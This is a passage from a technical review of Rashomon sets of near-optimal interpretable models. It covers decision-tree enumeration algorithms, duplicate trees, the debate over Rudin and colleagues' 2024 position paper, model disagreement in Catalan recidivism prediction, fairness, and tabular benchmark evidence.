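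RESPLIT saves time by searching less carefully near the leaves. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) observed in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that a greedy choice, which takes the split that looks best at that moment, reduces accuracy near the top of a tree but has very little effect near the bottom. RESPLIT searches the upper levels on the assumption that greedy splits will complete the tree. It then runs TreeFARMS on the small problems that remain at the bottom.

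On six datasets, using RESPLIT made an analysis of variable importance 8 to 74 times as fast, and the results correlated at 0.93 or higher with those from the full sets. The share of RESPLIT's trees that belonged to the Rashomon set ranged from 53% on an HIV dataset to 100% on COMPAS, and most of the others narrowly missed the threshold. These figures don't show how many good trees RESPLIT failed to find.

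*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Delft University of Technology, presents SORTeD, an exact algorithm that lists the best trees first. It keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split. If the best subtree on each side has an objective value of 0.10 (lower is better), the best combination has a value of 0.20. The next best combination must replace one of these subtrees with the second on its list. If the second-best subtrees have values of 0.40 on the left and 0.32 on the right, the algorithm replaces the subtree on the right, for a total of 0.42, and keeps the other combination, at 0.50, for later.

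An analyst can therefore stop after the best thousand trees without guessing the right ε beforehand. A short list is often enough to identify the most important features. On 26 of 29 datasets, the 100 best trees gave largely the same top five as the 10,000 best, though the full ranking was similar on only 17. Arslan and colleagues report that SORTeD was up to 100 times as fast as TreeFARMS.

PRAXIS, the lab's newest algorithm, no longer guarantees finding every near-optimal tree. For each split, it quickly builds a fairly good tree on either side and adds up their scores, where lower is better. If the total is over the limit, it discards the split. TreeFARMS discards a split only when even the best-case total is over the limit, but PRAXIS can discard a split it should keep, because its quick trees may not be the best ones. Suppose the limit is 0.22 and the quick trees score 0.10 and 0.13.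 PRAXIS discards the split, although a better tree on the right might score 0.11 and bring the total to 0.21. When PRAXIS keeps a split and then finds a better tree on one side, it raises the limit for the other side and searches again, which recovers some trees it would otherwise miss.

Heile and colleagues ran all four algorithms with λ = 0.02, ε = 0.03 and a maximum depth of five. A dash means the algorithm needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB of memory.

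| Dataset | Rows | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 12 s | 0.09 s |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 13 s | 6 min | 32 s | 1.2 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 min | 11 min | 49 s | 0.8 s |
| Helena | 65,196 | 156 | 38 s | 100 s | 9 min | 5 s |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 h | 43 min | 35 s |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | – | 40 min |

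PRAXIS was the fastest on every dataset. TreeFARMS was faster than SORTeD on three of the four datasets here that both completed, but SORTeD finished many others on which TreeFARMS failed.

Heile and colleagues measured how many trees PRAXIS misses by comparing its output with the exact set on 22 datasets, resampling each five times. At two values of λ, PRAXIS found on average at least 98% of the trees on every dataset, and usually all of them. That is probably good enough for an analyst who wants an accurate tree or a typical measure of importance. The lowest and highest importance values are less reliable, because either could come from a single missing tree. Nobody can run the same check on the Higgs data, because no exact algorithm finishes on it.

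Some questions may not require listing every near-optimal tree. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) describes a way to test whether a planned decision holds up across these trees. The test searches directly for a set of cases that one of the trees could group together and for which the decision would miss its target.

Researchers have also developed methods for other interpretable models. In an additive model, each feature contributes to the prediction separately. The weights can take any value, so the Rashomon set is infinite and can't be listed. Heile and colleagues describe a method from the lab that instead samples from a region around the best weights. Arslan and colleagues cite further work on rule sets and on risk scores, which add up a few whole-number points.

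### Features must be yes-or-no questions

All four algorithms require yes-or-no features, so an analyst must first turn a number such as age into questions such as "under 26?". The resulting list of trees is complete only for the questions the analyst chose. For COMPAS, Xin and colleagues split age at 21, 23, 26 and 46, so their Rashomon set cannot include a tree that splits at 30, however accurate it is.

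Babbar and colleagues explain that an analyst can keep every useful cut-off by placing one between each pair of neighbouring values in the data. But 60 different ages would then produce 59 features, and the total across variables quickly becomes too large. The lab's usual shortcut is to train a boosted model and keep only the cut-offs it uses. This works well for finding one accurate tree, but less well for studying which variables matter, because a variable that the boosted model ignored cannot appear in any tree on the list. For the coupon surveys, Xin and colleagues kept the 15 features that a boosted model ranked highest, so their importance ranges cover only those. Faster algorithms reduce this problem, since an analyst who can use hundreds of features has less need to select them in advance.

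### Different trees with the same predictions

Suppose a tree predicts rearrest only for people who are under 26 and have more than three prior offences. It can check age first or prior offences first, and the predictions will be identical. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call such trees predictively equivalent, and TreeFARMS counts them separately. They measured how common this is in sets of trees of depth three:

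| Dataset | Trees in the set | Trees with different logic |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Only 8 to 20% of the trees are distinct models. Many of the duplicates contain a last split with the same prediction on both sides, which TreeFARMS can remove if the user asks. On COMPAS this leaves 3,913 trees, still nearly twice the number of distinct models. The very large counts from the earlier experiments therefore probably overstate how much choice a user has.

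Duplicates also distort averages over the Rashomon set, because a model that can be written as 20 different trees counts 20 times. In a simulation where McTavish and colleagues knew the true importance of each variable, removing duplicates reduced the error of the lab's estimates by a little over a fifth. Duplicates have much less effect on the lowest and highest importance, since repeating a value changes neither.

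McTavish and colleagues detect duplicate trees by rewriting each one as the shortest equivalent logical formula, such as "under 26 and more than three priors". The formula can also give a prediction when information is missing. A person with no prior offences doesn't meet this formula at any age, so the prediction is known even if their age is missing and the tree checks age first. With half of all feature values missing, formulas from ordinary CART trees gave predictions for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the trees' branches did.

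Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object that finding the shortest formula can take exponential time. A tree may also have several shortest formulas, so the test can miss a duplicate unless the software always chooses among them the same way, which they argue is hard to guarantee. They give tests that avoid both problems and run in polynomial time. Speed matters little for trees of depth three, which contain at most seven questions. If the test missed any duplicates, the true numbers of different models are even lower than the table shows.

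## The 2024 position paper and the dispute over it (2024 to 2026)

Most learning algorithms return a single model. In their 2024 position paper, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin and colleagues argue that an algorithm should return every good model so that people can choose among them. They also argue that policy should change because so many good models exist.

### Choosing from the whole set

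People who can read a model usually find something wrong with it. A doctor might notice that the predicted risk falls as blood pressure rises. With a standard algorithm, the analyst has to turn that complaint into a constraint and run the search again, then repeat the process for each new complaint. Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck.

With a full list of good models, users can come up with a new rule after seeing the models, and the computer only has to drop those that break it. If none remain, users learn that no model in the class can obey the rule and stay within the tolerance. TreeFARMS and TimberTrek make this possible for decision trees, and GAM Changer lets users edit the weights of an additive model directly. Rudin and colleagues describe interaction with users as perhaps the hardest open problem in interpretable machine learning, a judgment based largely on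 their own experience.

### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

The whole set is also a better guide to which variables matter. Model class reliance, the lab's earlier measure, gives only the range of each variable's importance. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues showed in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) that this range can depend heavily on which cases happen to be in the data.

They took 124 cases from an artificial puzzle and resampled them 500 times, drawing 124 cases with replacement each time. Some resamples had ten good trees and others had more than ten thousand. In one resample, a variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good trees did not rely on it. In another, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, which would make the same variable essential.

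Their remedy is to average over the resamples:

1. Resample the data many times and list the Rashomon set for each resample.
2. In each set, find the share of models in which the variable's importance is at most k.
3. Average these shares over all the resamples.
4. Repeat for every value of k, which gives a full probability distribution for the variable's importance.

Suppose one resample has ten good trees, nine of which rely on a variable, and another has 10,000, of which 2,000 rely on it. The shares are 90% and 20%, which average to a 55% probability that the variable matters. Pooling all the trees would give about 20%, because nearly all of them come from the second resample. With 738 resamples, one can be 95% confident that each estimated probability is within 0.05 of its long-run value.

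In four simulations with known answers, the method separated every relevant variable from the irrelevant ones. Four other methods did too, but only this one gave ranges that contained the true importance about 95% of the time on new data.

Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV in 14,614 infected cells. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, ranked first, with a 78.4% probability of having some importance. They present this as strong evidence that good models need the gene. But the gene's model class reliance included zero in 96.2% of resamples, which means that in each of those resamples at least one good tree gained nothing from it. A more accurate claim would be that most good trees use the gene. The cells also came from only two donors, and resampling cells cannot show how the answer would differ in other people. The result is a lead for laboratory experiments,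 which is mainly how they intend it.

### Interpretable models by default

Rudin and colleagues want interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, provided the outcomes are noisy and interpretable models have already performed well on similar problems. They think predicting reoffending meets both conditions. They would still allow a black box if it is 100% accurate (their example is finding lesions in medical images), if nobody needs a reason for its output, or if there is no practical way to build an interpretable model.

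Rudin's earlier proposal ruled out a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, so somebody had to produce that model first. Making interpretable models the default puts the burden on whoever wants the black box. However, the default has an exception for impractical cases, which a company could claim after barely trying to build an interpretable model.

They also argue that a legal right to an explanation is a poor substitute. Companies want to keep their models secret, so they may tell an applicant only that "factors A and B" were important. The applicant cannot check whether that is true or whether other factors counted.

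The paper's impact statement goes further than its policy section. In the impact statement, Rudin and colleagues write that the presence of noise alone is enough to determine, before seeing any data, whether simpler accurate models will exist, and that policymakers can use this to justify a mandate. The lab's theorems do not establish that, and it fits badly with the paper's advice that analysts first measure the accuracy of black boxes and then try to match it. The version that requires evidence from similar problems is much easier to defend.

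Rudin's later talks do not change the position much. In *Many Good Models Leads To…*, a 2025 talk, she again called for interpretable models by default in high-stakes settings. In her keynote at a 2026 conference of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research and analytics, she included an explicit condition, saying that defaulting to black boxes is unjustified when interpretable alternatives perform just as well.

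### When good models disagree about a person

A defendant who can read the model that rated them high risk may still ask why the court did not use an equally accurate model that would have rated them low. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that accuracy alone cannot justify the choice. More accurate models may not solve the problem, because complex models are more sensitive to chance differences in training and so may disagree more about individuals even as their accuracy improves. Black and colleagues do see one benefit, which is that an applicant whom one lender refuses may succeed with another that uses a different model.

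Rudin and colleagues treat disagreement among good models as something to measure. An analyst who has the whole Rashomon set can report the highest and lowest predictions that any good model makes for a person. The range shows how much the models disagree about that person, but someone still has to decide the case.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how many people this affects in a real system. Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo took records of 17,542 releases, each with 43 features, and identified who returned to prison for a new offence within five years. They then built point-scoring models with a method Rudin had helped develop. Starting from each model, they searched for others whose loss was at most one percentage point higher and whose error rates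 differed as little as possible by age, sex and nationality. Ten runs produced 78 models.

They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models chosen at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. For the rest, more than 500 people, the prediction depended on which model was used.

Agreement could have been much lower. Singh and Castillo prove that if K models have an average error of L, two of them must agree on at least about

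1 − 2L(1 − L) × K/(K − 1)

of cases. With 78 models and an error of 35%, that is only 54%. These models agreed far more often because they tended to make mistakes about the same people, most of them close to the cut-off between the two predictions.

Singh and Castillo conclude that the disagreement is limited, though 30% seems a lot for decisions about someone's liberty. The share would probably be higher in the full Rashomon set, because Singh and Castillo did not list every good model and kept only those that met their fairness and other constraints. Adding models can only increase the number of people about whom at least one model disagrees.

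They solve this by giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, so the system predicts a return to prison only if every model does. The table compares this policy with the alternatives on the 2019 releases.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Non-returners wrongly flagged | Returners missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
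| Single point score (average of ten) | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with a single score, the policy would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people and miss nearly 80 more who return. Balanced accuracy hardly changes, so a higher cut-off on one score might have much the same effect. But a defendant could then still object that the court ignored a more favourable model, an objection the lowest-risk policy removes. The policy is less transparent than using one score, because a person would have to work through the other 77 models to confirm that their score is the lowest, even though each model is readable. It also suits punishment better than lending, where it would mean approving anyone whom even one model approves.

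### Fairer models in the set

Equally accurate models can also treat groups differently. Black and colleagues explain that under US law, a lender can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally, if a less discriminatory practice would serve the same business need. A large Rashomon set makes such an alternative more likely to exist. Rudin and colleagues propose searching the set for the fairest model, which would also let outsiders check a lender's claim that no fairer model would meet its needs.

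Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated how much fairness such a search could gain on three standard datasets. They considered every possible way of assigning yes-or-no predictions to N people (2^N in total), without restricting themselves to a model class. If a person has probability p of a "yes" outcome, reversing the best prediction for them adds |2p − 1| expected errors, which is 0.04 for someone at 52% and 0.9 for someone at 95%. To give two groups the same rate of positive predictions, the algorithm starts with the reversals that narrow the gap between them and add the fewest expected errors.

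Closing the gap this way lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on the German credit data and a health dataset, and by slightly more than two points on the Adult income data. Models drawn at random from the set were much less fair than the fairest one, so an analyst who chooses on accuracy alone is unlikely to get a particularly fair model. This supports searching for one deliberately.

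The small loss of accuracy is a best case, though. The calculation uses group membership to reverse predictions person by person. A short decision tree cannot treat people individually, and legal scholars disagree about how far the law allows the use of protected characteristics to reduce disparities. A fair tree might lose more accuracy, or there might not be one within the tolerance.

Fairness gains on the training data may also not carry over to the test data. In the Catalan study, the single point scores' false positive rates differed between groups by 30 points on the training data but only 2.5 points on the test data. Their largest gap on the test data was about 6 points, in false negative rates, and the search for fairer models reduced the largest gap to about 5. Rudin and colleagues cite a similar warning from other researchers, who found that averaging over resamples was enough to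 produce a fair model on datasets known for bias. A method that appears to repair unfairness may therefore only be correcting an unlucky choice of model.

### Causes other than noise

The lab attributes large Rashomon sets mainly to noise in the outcomes, though it also mentions problems where the classes are far apart. Parikh (2026) gives a broader account in *Why are there many equally good models?* and asks which causes would disappear with more data.

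| Type of cause | Example | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | A small, noisy sample cannot show which model is better | Yes |
| Structural | Nobody recorded an important variable | No |
| Procedural | The algorithm stops early, or the analyst allows only small trees | Not in itself; better algorithms or a wider model class might |

The distinction matters when two models disagree about a loan applicant. The lender can collect more records if the sample is too small, but if it never asks about job security, more records without that information may not resolve the disagreement.

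Parikh writes that the statistical kind vanishes with infinite data, but this depends on what counts as equally good. With enough data, an analyst could tell which of two models is better, however small the difference. But if the tolerance is fixed at, say, five points, every model whose true loss is well within five points of the best model's stays in the set. Label noise also narrows the true gaps between models, however many cases there are. More data mainly weakens a different part of the lab's argument, in which an analyst simplifies the model class to avoid overfitting.

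Parikh's point about restricted classes is more awkward for the lab. Requiring interpretable models can itself create multiplicity, because many small models may approximate a complicated pattern about equally badly. Finding many such models therefore doesn't guarantee that any of them matches a black box. Parikh still agrees with Rudin that simple models often match complex ones on tabular data.

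### Accuracy on tabular benchmarks

Rudin and colleagues write that on tabular data "most machine learning algorithms perform equally well". Recent benchmarks do not support such a general claim. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods across many datasets by Elo, a chess rating system. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a method with a 400-point lead should win about ten times for each loss. The table also reports improvability, which is how far the best method's error falls below a given method's error, averaged over the datasets. Each method in the table is an ensemble of tuned versions.

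| Method | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 1414 | 8.3% |
| Linear | Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

CatBoost's 570-point lead over the linear model implies that it should win about 96% of the time. If the linear model's error on a dataset were 0.20, an improvability of 30.6% would mean that the best method's error was about 0.14.

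Tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, have since moved further ahead. Three versions of one such model, Kumo-Tabular, take the top places in the full ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), and the best has a win rate of 94.6%. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its strongest version beats AutoGluon, an automated system that contains foundation models, on 79 to 82% of data splits.

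These figures overstate the case against interpretable models in some ways. Elo counts a tiny win the same as a large one, and improvability is relative, so a fall in error from 1% to 0.7% counts as a 30% improvement. A linear model is also a weak representative of interpretable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In predicting a number, linear models were near the bottom, well behind explainable boosting machines, which learn a separate curve for each feature. In predicting one of two classes, most methods performed about equally well, with explainable boosting machines slightly ahead. One would expect similar results across methods if many good models exist, but the study did not include black boxes, so its results cannot show whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

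An average over all kinds of tables also doesn't test Rudin's narrower claim about noisy outcomes. The Catalan study is a better test, and its point scores reached 70.0% against CatBoost's 70.7%. Singh and Castillo concluded that this undermines the case for replacing RisCanvi with boosted trees, which an outside audit had recommended. Together with the FICO results, this is good evidence for Rudin's claim in credit and reoffending. For tabular data in general, the evidence now favours black boxes on accuracy, and an analyst has to check whether a particular problem is an exception.

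### Images, text and neural networks

The position paper is mainly about tabular data. For text, Rudin wrote only "I don't know the answer" in her 2025 slides. For images and medical signals, she recommends neural networks with interpretable parts. *XNNTab* (2025) applies a similar idea to tables, with a network that predicts from learned combinations of features that a person can interpret.

Rudin's main example is Mirai, a neural network that predicts breast cancer up to five years ahead from mammograms. When Rudin's team copied the image of one breast onto both sides, Mirai's risk scores were low, which suggested that it relied on differences between the two breasts. The team then replaced one of Mirai's complex components with a simple detector of asymmetry. According to the report of the 2026 keynote, the new model performed nearly as well. Doctors can see where the asymmetry is, but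 the new model still uses neural network layers to process the images, so a person cannot follow the whole calculation.

In neural networks, too, the size of a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much its members disagree. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks on tabular and image data, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-best networks, but those networks disagreed more. Changing the order of the training data generally produced more near-best networks, with less disagreement among them.

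A large set of good networks does not imply that a good simple model exists. The lab's packing argument requires every good model to have a simple model close to it. Short trees may be close enough for some tabular datasets, but it is not clear what kind of simple model would be for images or text.
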